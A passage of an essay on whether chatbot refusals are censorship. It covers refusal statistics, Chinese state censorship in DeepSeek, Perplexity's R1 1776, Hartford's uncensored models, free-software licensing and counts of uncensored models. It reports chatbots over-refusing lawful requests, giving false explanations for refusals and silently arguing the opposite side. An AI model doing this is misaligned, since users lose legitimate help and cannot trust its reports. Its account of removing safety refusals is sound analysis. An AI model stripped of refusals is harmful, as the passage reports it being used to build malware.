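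The 2024 results fit this distinction closely. Of the 58 refusals, 55 were refusals to write Facebook posts. The chatbots supplied the arguments 94% of the time, though sometimes grudgingly. Inflection's Pi, for example, wrote 55 words making the case against transgender athletes' participation and 92 rebutting it. Claude 2, the most restrictive, gave the arguments every time but refused to write any of the posts. The headline figure of over 40% therefore mostly measures how often chatbots refused to write posts. It is fair to complain when a chatbot writes for only one side, but "bias" describes that better than "censorship".

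Users also have more alternatives than they did in 2024. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models 64 lawful prompts each. They counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal. This table gives the share of requests each model fulfilled.

| Company and model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All prompts, 2025 | All prompts, 2024 |
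|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral AI, Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The comparison with 2024 is rough because the researchers expanded the set of prompts. Still, a user whom Claude refused in 2025 could ask Grok, so it is hard to argue that refused users have nowhere else to go. Refusals are also much rarer on ordinary material. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which drew on Wikipedia articles, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%.

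The think tank The Future of Free Speech says in *That Violates My Policies*, the summary of its October 2025 findings, that outright refusal is rare. That fits Greene and Shapiro's companion study better than it fits the table. They turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to argue both sides of each, as a direct answer and as a social media post. None of the models refused. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, Grok 6% and Gemini 3%.

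Some of these reversals may be harmless. One question, for example, was whether event organizers should put safety first, and few people want a post arguing that they shouldn't. But the models switched sides without notice. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a blog post about the 2024 test, law professor Eugene Volokh had already wondered whether models that openly refuse some requests also subtly slant the answers they do give. Subtle slanting is worse than a refusal for someone who wants information, because a refused user knows to look elsewhere.

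The replies about tailored help and about alternatives conflict, because a refusal achieves little if users can get everything the model offers elsewhere, and leaves them without an alternative if they can't. Separating information from labour resolves this. Facts and arguments remain available when a model refuses, though its help in assembling them may not. Article 19 gives people a right to look for information, and it is a stretch to read that as a right to have a company's machine do the work. This answer will weaken if models become the only practical way to find things out.

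### DeepSeek and R1-1776

In China the state is openly involved. Companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it to the public, and 611 services were registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Chinese rules also require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values".

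Ollama's *r1-1776* includes an example in which a user asked DeepSeek-R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, and the model recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan instead of answering. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 sensitive topics in China, then repeated the requests without mentioning the country. Sometimes the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

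To test whether Chinese models refuse more often for reasons other than censorship, such as weaker technology or a different market, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which it should not have done if those other reasons fully explained it.

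Safety training is another possible explanation, and *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle propaganda, checked for it with 50 factually grounded criticisms of China. One was that China's military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A model that rejects only falsehoods should accept these statements. Ten of the 19 models treated them much like other political content, and Claude Opus 5 worked with them more readily than with harmless material. But political censorship accounted for part of the two Chinese labs' low scores.

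Counts of open refusals probably understate the problem because they leave out deflections. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models deflected, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their Chinese-language answers on politics, compared with 2% in English.

This refusal is censorship by the definition above because a state requires it, it withholds facts and opinions that Article 19 protects, and people in China have few other places to ask. It does less damage to a user in Paris, who has plenty of other places to ask, but it still results from the state's requirement.

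DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so others can try to undo the censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages to check that it no longer dodged sensitive subjects, according to its download page, *R1 1776*.

The check missed censorship that remained in a compressed version of the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) mapped the subjects that several models refuse, without starting from a fixed list. They found that the full version of a smaller R1 1776 model discussed Tiananmen freely, but a compressed version, which needs less memory, still refused ten groups of topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full version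 but served customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Open weights let an outsider reverse a state's censorship, but until the fix, Perplexity's paying customers got a model that still had some of it.

### Refusals to criticize repressive governments

The Oversight Board studied companies that are not known to have received instructions from any foreign government. In March 2026 its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They picked five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent seven requests about every target, five times each, in English and from an Australian internet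 address. They collected 13,524 responses.

Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for political criticism. The models refused these 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. There was no such gap in requests for opinions, which the models refused 41% of the time for both groups, or for material about violence, which they nearly always refused.

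Models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for criticism in the permissive group and 59% in the restrictive one, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Some of the models' explanations were false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it made the flyer against President Trump five times out of five. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not bind a user in Australia.

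The board writes that this pattern "could constitute" "censorship-by-proxy", but it does not claim to know the cause. The results do not consistently match local speech laws. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it protects free speech. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey jails people for insulting its president. The models may be reacting to how sensitive or dangerous a subject seems in their training text.

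Governments can influence a chatbot's training text without contacting the lab that builds it. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers attributed such differences to government influence on the training text, but found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

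Caution may also partly explain the refusals. Chatbots mentioned the danger to protesters in several refusals, and a flyer against the Thai king can put its author in prison. But protesters usually know that risk better than a chatbot does, and the more harshly a government punishes dissent, the more refusals made for this reason protect it.

Political criticism is lawful in Australia and strongly protected by Article 19, so refusing to write the flyer is a much more serious failing than refusing to write a joke. It is still not clearly censorship, because other models will write the flyer and nobody has shown that a government caused the refusals. It would be censorship if a lab had trained its model to avoid insulting the Thai king so that it could sell the model in Thailand, because Thai law would then be the reason a user in Brisbane got no flyer.

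### Refusals on weapons

Rager and colleagues found that the models they studied differed sharply on politics but behaved alike on most illegal activities. All of them refused requests about weapons and explosives. The compressed version of R1 1776, which its maker advertises as free of censorship, also refused these requests.

If lawfulness were the only question, some of these refusals would look like censorship, since Americans may legally publish a good deal about how weapons work. They look less like censorship on the other questions, because the labs have their own reasons to refuse, what they withhold is mostly practical help, and the books are still in libraries. Article 19 allows even a state to restrict speech to protect public order. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who object to most refusals, agree that chatbots should not produce bomb-making manuals or plans for school shootings.

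This defence covers only narrow refusals. A model that won't explain to a student how the Manhattan Project was organized, or to a reporter what sarin does to the body, is withholding information rather than help with an attack. This is over-refusal, and a company acting alone can do it without being a censor. Requests about hacking raise a further problem because many of the people refused are defending their own systems.

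### The "woke AI" order

The complaint about refusals became U.S. government policy on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Conservatives had been collecting examples of bias for years. Greene and Shapiro recall a 2023 claim that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Trump. The order adds other examples, including a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

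The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

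The government is acting as a customer here, and customers may specify what they buy. The order lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions, and it expressly leaves the private market alone, so on paper it takes nothing away from the public.

Yet a government is using money to influence what models say about lawful political subjects, and it has named the viewpoint it dislikes. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a lab that wants federal contracts has a reason to change its public model. Any resulting change would be closer to censorship than a lab's own decision that its model won't write a Facebook post, even if the model refused less often as a result. People who dislike refusals because they don't want anyone steering what they read have as much reason to object to this order as to the labs.

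### Where the word fits

"Censorship" is the right word for DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Tiananmen, and it would be right for an American model that refused to express lawful opinions because Beijing or Washington wanted it to. The word is misleading when a lab decides for itself that its model won't ghostwrite a post or help with a bomb. It can also distract from the better complaint that a chatbot is biased when it argues only one side, or misleads its user when it invents a policy to explain a refusal. A lab can test for both faults and correct them without anyone having to prove that the lab is a censor.

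Users often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a company's caution or a government's demand. Google and Meta publish figures on government requests to remove content from their services. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose any government requests that affect their models' answers, including requests made during training, and to tell users when a legal restriction caused a refusal.

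## Who should control a model on your own computer

Some people who object to refusals say that a model running on their own computer belongs to them, so it should do what they ask. They can argue this without showing that anyone has censored them. Programmers have argued over versions of this claim since the 1980s, first about software and later about discs and phones.

### Freedom zero

One of the four freedoms that define free software is the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* calls this "freedom 0" because it was a late addition to the list. Around 1990 there were only three freedoms, numbered from one. The project then realized that it needed to mention the freedom to run the program, and put it first because it was more basic than the others, which kept their numbers. Only the user's purpose matters, so a business or an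 army may run the program without telling the developer why.

Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, compares software to a pen. People can write horrible things with a pen, including an order to torture a dissident, but he argues that nobody should accept a pen that comes with conditions on what its owner may write. He thinks the state is right to punish someone who commits fraud with a free program. He also argues that conditions on use would be impractical. People disagree about ethics, so one developer would ban meat processing and another would ban spinach. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and its users would have to check every licence before starting any task.

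A model can refuse requests without violating freedom zero. The GNU Project says that a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs may be useless but still respects freedom zero, because nobody has stopped the user from running it. The other freedoms let users remove the "arbitrary nuisance code" and share the result. Stallman also says that developers need not write features for activities they disapprove of.

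Stallman's principles give people the right to alter a program that doesn't do what they want, but don't require developers to supply one that does. By this reasoning, a lab may train its model to decline requests about explosives, as long as users may retrain it to answer them. The lab may not attach a licence that forbids some uses, or sell a device that runs only the lab's own version.

In August 2023, Stallman applied these principles to language models in a message to a GNU mailing list. He tentatively concluded that developers should release a model's weights under a free licence because the weights help control how the system behaves, and that it doesn't much matter whether they count as data or code. In every example he had heard of, the weights were either secret or under a licence that restricted freedom zero. That is no longer true of every model. DeepSeek, for instance, released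 R1 under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on use.

### Locked discs and locked phones

The ownership claim reached a wider public when companies began selling products that buyers could not fully control. Many of the people who defended DeCSS wanted to play their own DVDs on their own computers, and they resented the law against breaking the DVDs' encryption as much as the encryption itself. In July 2010, Boing Boing's *EFF wins enormous victory against DRM* complained that companies with ridiculous business models could "count on the government to police them" at their customers' expense.

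The news behind that article was about the iPhone, which ran only applications that Apple had approved. More than a million owners had reportedly jailbroken their phones, altering them to run other applications. They risked lawsuits under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law the film studios had used against DeCSS. However, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the law's ban on breaking digital locks every three years, and EFF applied for an exemption.

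The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) sets out EFF's three arguments for allowing jailbreaking. The first is that some jailbreaks only add software to the phone, which Apple's licence arguably allowed. The second is that the phone's owner also owns the copy of Apple's software on it, and the law lets owners adapt their copies. The third is that altering a phone for private, noncommercial purposes is fair use, an exception to copyright.

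EFF won the exemption. "If you bought it, you own it," its civil liberties director, Jennifer Granick, told reporters, according to the technology site Icrontic. But the reason given in the part of the decision that EFF quoted in its announcement is that changes made purely to let a phone run independent programs are fair uses. The exemption covered only changes made for that purpose, and only applications that the owner had obtained lawfully. It also didn't require Apple to cooperate, and Icrontic pointed out that Apple could still disable jailbroken phones. EFF won a renewal for smartphones in 2012.

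Campaigners for the right to modify devices have since found AI useful. *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (Gingerich, November 2026) describes a growing number of reports of people getting into their own locked devices, nearly always with help from a language model. Refusing to help them would protect the manufacturer from its customer, though a model usually can't verify whether the person asking owns the device.

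### Hartford's four reasons

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, applied the ownership claim to AI in his May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. At the time, many developers trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. A person could therefore download another developer's model, run it at home and still get refusals based on OpenAI's rules.

Hartford uses "alignment" to mean the values and limits trained into a model. He calls OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and thinks a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. He then gives four reasons why people should also have models without alignment.

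Hartford first argues that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, and that other countries, religions and parties deserve their own models. Evidence that chatbots will write for one side of a political dispute but not the other gives this some support. But a model for a strict religious community would probably refuse more than ChatGPT does, so the argument supports letting people choose what a model refuses rather than removing refusals altogether. One commenter asked how Hartford could identify biased answers without substituting his own bias.

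Hartford also argues that alignment interferes with valid uses. Novelists need characters who murder and torture, some adults want erotic roleplay, and a person may wonder how a bomb works without wanting to build one. The novelist is a good example of over-refusal, though a lab could help by training a model that writes such characters and still refuses other requests. The bomb is a harder case. Hartford says that spreading instructions for bombs "is not a worthy goal". He could answer that a model at home, unlike a public chatbot, serves only its curious owner, but he publishes his models for anyone to download.

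The best-known passage is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster, car and knife all do what he wants, and asks why a model on his computer should "get to decide for itself" whether to answer. His case is stronger than that wording suggests, because a developer made the decision by choosing the training examples, which means a stranger's rule is operating on a machine he paid for.

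Hartford calls his last reason composability. A developer would start with a model that follows instructions but has no built-in limits, and each group would add its own limits. He says this requires an unaligned base. That claim is too strong, because Perplexity built R1 1776 from a censored model. An unaligned base may still be easier to work with.

Composability also puts someone other than the user in control. Hartford told 404 Media in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that alignment belongs "in the hands of the service providers", so that a Catholic charity, Planned Parenthood and Disney could each have a suitable AI. A person using the charity's chatbot would get the charity's refusals. That is a reasonable way to run a service, but it has little to do with who owns the computer.

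### Dolphin and its backers

Later in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, announced grants for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. He told 404 Media that the firm had paid for the computing power to train Dolphin, his open version of a Microsoft model called Orca. The firm did not disclose the amount, took no stake, and had no control over the project. It could decide whether he thanked it publicly, and it planned a dinner where grant recipients might come up with startup ideas. The firm also supported the developer of a popular tool for running models at home.

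The firm's stated reason was that retraining models requires expensive hardware that independent developers often can't afford. A powerful company was covering some of the hobbyists' costs, so the conflict was not simply between hobbyists and powerful companies. Control at home can also depend on money, because a computer that runs a model comfortably may be far too weak to retrain it.

404 Media tested one version of Dolphin with a question about suicide. The model first gave a warning and a helpline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. Hartford argued that the information was already in the underlying model and that whoever hosts the service should choose the limits. When someone runs the model alone at home, the host is also the person at risk. Ownership is a weak argument here because a person in a crisis may badly need a limit they would have removed on a better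 day.

Hartford also founded a group, Cognitive Computations, which lists "unalignment" among its technical interests. Its core values include integrity, curiosity and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the Second Amendment's right to bear arms. Unlike the toaster comparison, the comparison to arms implies that models can hurt others, which is the reason people argue about guns.

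### The toaster, the knife and the car

Ownership is a good argument against restrictions that only serve a manufacturer, but a weaker one against restrictions that protect other people. If a toaster wouldn't toast a rival company's bread, its owner would be right to feel cheated, and nobody else would have a stake in the matter. But many places restrict carrying a knife in public, even if its owner bought it lawfully, and drivers need a licence, and usually insurance, to drive their own cars on the road.

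Removing a model's refusals is closely comparable to removing the emission controls from a car. US federal law forbids owners to remove the controls that the manufacturer installed, because other people have to breathe the exhaust. But Congress made that law through a process that drivers can influence. A refusal policy that a lab wrote alone lacks that authority, even when the policy is sensible.

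Depending on the request, a model can be like a toaster, which rarely endangers other people, or like a car, which can. Helping to write a murder scene for a novel endangers nobody, but helping someone break into a hospital's network endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and owning the computer doesn't justify imposing it on them. The same model can do both, so anyone who removes all of its refusals in order to write the novel also removes those that protect the hospital.

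Hartford put the case against himself to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and published the exchange. Hartford, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, says he chose it because his human opponents were shrill. GPT-4 raised five objections:

- People will misuse models that have no limits.
- Hate groups would get models too.
- A compliant answer may still be inaccurate or harmful.
- The toaster comparison fails because AI can affect all of society, so it needs some form of accountability.
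- Removing refusals is a technical fix for what is partly an ethical and legal problem.

GPT-4's objection to the toaster comparison is right but vague, because it gives no reason why holding the user responsible wouldn't be enough accountability. Hartford ends the essay by telling users that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. A fuller objection would be that punishment comes after the harm, and that some harms are too large, or the people who cause them too hard to catch, for punishment to be enough.

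Hartford then asked for a counter-rebuttal, and GPT-4 produced one arguing that society should educate users and punish misuse instead of restricting the tool. It gave driving as an example: we let people drive, set rules and hold them accountable. It didn't mention that people must pass a driving test first, which is a restriction that applies before any misuse. Hartford concluded that both sides had some validity, but "my argument is stronger and, of course, correct". Because GPT-4 argued each side on request, the exchange shows that OpenAI's model would readily make the case for uncensored models, but not what OpenAI thought.

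Software is much easier to copy than a toaster, a point missing from both Hartford's argument and GPT-4's output. The GNU Project draws the same contrast with chairs, sandwiches and gasoline, and sees it as a reason to give users more freedom. Easy copying also limits the ownership argument, because thousands of people can run an altered model once someone publishes it, while altering a car changes only that car. "My knife cuts what I want" may justify what Hartford does with a model at home. To justify publishing it, he needs a further reason, such as Stallman's freedom to share modified versions, a free-speech claim, or evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm.

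### Restrictions that hackers wrote themselves

Hackers have also tried to limit how other people use their software. In November 2002, Hacktivismo, an offshoot of the Texas hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, published a licence for programs meant to get around internet censorship and surveillance. Hacktivismo's *License To Chill* announced that nobody could add spyware to the programs and that no government with a policy or practice of violating human rights could use them. If a government broke the terms, both Hacktivismo and users could sue it, and the licence treated the violation as a waiver of the immunity that governments normally have in foreign courts.

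Hacktivismo admitted that this was neither free nor open-source software and called it "enhanced source". It argued that its method was much like that of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free software licence. The GPL also sets political conditions, since anyone who distributes a modified program has to keep it free, and Hacktivismo had simply added more human rights to the list. An important difference is that the GPL's conditions apply to people who distribute the program, while Hacktivismo's also apply to people who only run it.

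The GNU Project rejected the licence in 2002, though it agreed that the conduct the licence banned was inexcusable. It wrote that if it were ever going to make an exception to freedom zero, this would be the place. But it judged the restrictions unnecessary or ineffective. The GPL already lets anyone find spyware in a modified program and publish a clean version, and a government that violates human rights can use other software or declare itself exempt.

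The second point is persuasive about governments, which control the courts that would have to enforce the licence, but less so about companies and individuals. Matthew Garrett, a free software developer, raised a deeper doubt on his blog, mjg59 (2019). He asked whether "any purpose" is the right standard if people can use software to take away others' freedom, and said he had no solution.

AI developers took up use restrictions twenty years after Hacktivismo. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote a licence for its language model BLOOM and then adapted it into a general one, OpenRAIL-M. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the BLOOM licence restricts uses that worried the developers because of the model's technical limits or for ethical and legal reasons. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, says OpenRAIL lets people use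 and adapt a model for free, including commercially, but that the restrictions also apply to any model derived from it.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) cites a study in which the share of models with such licences rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. It is much harder to find out whether users obey them. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wondered how far the terms were there to express ethical concern and how far to stop unethical uses, since the drafters could have done more to stop them.

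In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, called these licences "nonfree and unethical". In a post quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it complained that they don't require developers to release what users need to control a model, such as the training data and the source code. A company could attach a list of forbidden uses to a model, call it responsible and keep all of that secret. Several Slashdot readers replied, as Hacktivismo had, that the GPL imposes restrictions too.

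An OpenRAIL licence prohibits some uses of a model without making the model any less capable of them, whereas a trained refusal changes the model's behaviour but may leave the user free to retrain it. The Free Software Foundation's freedom zero, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, rules out the licence but permits the refusal. A programmer who objects to every refusal on a home computer is therefore asking for more than the foundation does.

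### Open weights as property

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that open weights are the only way an AI can "truly be the user's property". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let people use their models temporarily, under rules that he finds increasingly restrictive. He thinks that if the economy comes to depend on AI, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen", farmers who own their land, or as "corporate serfs".

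The export-control order of June 2026 illustrates his point. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, but a person with a downloaded model would have kept it. "Property" here means practical control more than legal title, since developers usually license their weights, sometimes with restrictions on use. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) similarly finds that downloading a model gives a person autonomy and privacy that access through a company does not guarantee.

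People who control a model on their own computer still depend on some company to give away a newer one. Paris and colleagues point out that few organizations can afford to develop a highly capable model, so publishing one doesn't give everyone the ability to make the next. Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

Alexander also acknowledges that criminals could use open models for hacking, harassment or terrorism. He expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious disaster. Yet he opposes spending political effort on a ban now, partly because the supporters of open weights "have a point" about freedom. His property argument is therefore a reason to accept some risk, but he does not treat ownership as a right that overrides other people's safety.

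### Models on someone else's server

The argument that "my computer should obey me" does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which run on other people's computers. Long before chatbots became popular, Stallman argued in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* that you can control a program someone else wrote if it is free software, but you can never control a service that someone else runs.

Stallman thinks this is wrong when the service does work that is essentially the user's own. His test is whether the user could in principle do the whole job on their own machines, given the right software and enough computing power. Translating a text passes, but buying something from a shop doesn't, because a purchase needs a seller. Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as drafting a letter or fixing a program, also passes. But Stallman's remedy is to stop using the service, and he doesn't say that its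 operator must do whatever the user asks.

Hartford similarly defends limits on public chatbots and applies the ownership claim only to models people run at home. The Free Software Foundation also wants users to have the means to control their models. In March 2026, it urged Anthropic and other developers to release their trained models and source code to users, after finding that Anthropic's training data might include a book the foundation had published under a free licence, according to Suber (2026), in *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License*. Such a release would let people change the refusals themselves.

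US officials drew the same line between devices and services in 2024, when researchers sought an exemption like the one for phones. They wanted to test AI systems for biased, sexually explicit and other harmful outputs without breaking the law on digital locks. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from the copyright law. Another official said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself. The phone exemption had helped people who already had the device, but an exemption from the same law would not have stopped an AI company from closing a researcher's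 account.

Users of hosted models also have some claims, though weaker ones than people who run a model on their own computer. Because they pay for a service, they can fairly expect the company to describe the service's limits honestly and to tell them when it switches them to a less capable model. They can also move to another provider, but they aren't entitled to an answer to every question.

Renting a computer is different from using a hosted model. Stallman counts a rented server as "virtually your computer" if you choose the software that runs on it, though he warns that your data is less secure there than at home. This matters because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. On his view, someone who loads such a model onto a rented machine has the same claim to control it as someone who runs it at home.

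## Whether copying defeats control

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home, or on a rented machine, has a copy that its developer cannot take back. Many programmers conclude that refusals are futile, and some that labs should stop training them into models at all. This reasoning runs three claims together:

- Nobody can recall a program or a model once copies are in circulation.
- Therefore controls on it don't work.
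- Therefore the controls are wrong.

Once information has been copied, it can almost never be fully recalled. A rule meant to retrieve every copy will therefore fail, but one meant to delay a release or keep casual users away from it may still work. Whether a control works is also a separate question from whether it is justified. People break burglary laws every day, yet few people want to repeal them. China's limits on political speech by chatbots work fairly well inside China, but that doesn't justify them.

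### PGP, DVDs and Digg

Philip Zimmermann rushed to release his encryption program PGP in June 1991 because a bill in the US Senate urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read people's messages. He gave the program away, others posted it online, and copies soon appeared abroad despite US export rules. Customs agents opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

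In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers could scan back into a computer. As Karn had found, the export rules did not cover printed programs, so people could legally carry the book out of the country. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning thousands of exported printed pages.

By then nobody could have recalled PGP, yet the export rules still had a large effect because companies with something to lose obeyed them. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans strong encryption and gave most foreigners a version that a determined attacker could break. A person in Berlin could download PGP, but few people did, and most relied on whatever came with their browser. The rules didn't stop cryptographers from using strong encryption, but they kept it from almost everyone else and left ordinary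 people less safe. Programmers were right to oppose the rules, whether or not anyone had copied PGP.

In the California trade secrets suit over the program DeCSS, a court accepted that copying had ended a legal control. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the scrambling system CSS, argued that somebody must have broken a licence agreement to learn the system's secrets, so anyone who posted DeCSS was spreading stolen information. *The Digital Rights Movement* (Postigo, 2012) describes how the defendants responded. One of them, a graduate student at Berkeley, told the court that breaking CSS would make a fine homework exercise. The trial judge ordered people to stop posting the program but let them discuss it and link to it. Most of the defendants kept posting it anyway, and supporters held contests for new ways to spread the code.

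In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that free speech did not rule out an order against publishing a trade secret, but it told the appeals court to check whether CSS was still a secret. In February 2004 the appeals court lifted the order against Andrew Bunner. According to Postigo, the court reasoned that an eager audience had republished the code so quickly and widely that CSS had probably stopped being a secret before the trial judge acted.

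That reasoning fits trade secrets because the law protects them only while they are secret. DeCSS was just as easy to find in New York, but the judges in *Corley* still upheld a ban on it. The program also didn't end the film industry's control over DVDs. In 2009 a federal judge barred RealNetworks, a large software company, from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive. Hobbyists could still copy films, but most people never got an easy, advertised way to do it.

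In May 2007 a much smaller secret caused a revolt at Digg, a news site whose readers voted on links. Somebody had extracted a 32-character key that helped to unlock high-definition discs, which used a newer encryption system. After the system's licensing body sent legal threats, Digg deleted posts containing the key and closed some accounts. Users then posted the key so often that it filled the front page. That night Kevin Rose, a Digg founder, announced that the site would stop deleting the key and accept the consequences. The licensing body changed the key for later discs, but hackers had found the replacement by the time those discs reached the shops.

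Digg failed to suppress the key because it was short enough to fit in a headline and because the site depended on the people who were posting it. The weights of a large model are harder to spread. According to Forkast, those of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes. Most people who want a model that large need a company willing to host it.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly to one another. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and hobbyists began retraining the models for their own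 purposes.

Meta never got the leaked copies back. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most companies to use them commercially. People who think controls are pointless often cite this sequence, but it is unclear how much the leak influenced Meta, which had commercial reasons to give away something that OpenAI was selling.

The leak also provides little evidence about refusals. The first LLaMA models had been trained to continue text but not to decline requests, so there were no refusals to remove. The leak defeated Meta's control over who could use the models. The refusals that annoyed Hartford a few months later had come from ChatGPT.

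### Counting uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) both counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face. The later study, from the AI security firm 10a Labs, found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

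| | Garcia and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Up to September 9, 2025 |
| Search | 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, plus everything from 15 prolific accounts | 18 keywords |
| Sorting | GPT-5 classified each result | Fixed rules applied to names, tags and settings |
| Repositories found | 12,360 | 8,608 |
| Original models | 3,471 | Not counted separately |

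A repository is a page holding one model or several versions of it. Sokhansanj's 8,608 should therefore be compared with 12,360, which includes copies, models merged from several others, and 178 collections of training data. Some of the difference is growth, since the 10a Labs count runs six months longer. The methods also differ. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay", which may catch models adapted for fiction with their refusals intact. Garcia and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard such false matches, about 30% of the results, but no human checked its output. Both totals are rough, but either is far too large for anyone to retrieve the models one by one.

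Sokhansanj also tested some of the altered models on unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1% on average, against 18.8% for unaltered models, so a model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse quite often. The repositories had at least 43 million downloads in total, only slightly more than a single popular Alibaba model. The download count also overstates the number of users, because a person who sets up a new machine may download the same model again.

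Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, to see what people build with these models. They sorted the 44,705 results and kept 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. They classed 25% of these as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that exploits the lack of guardrails. One program is advertised as a malware generator.

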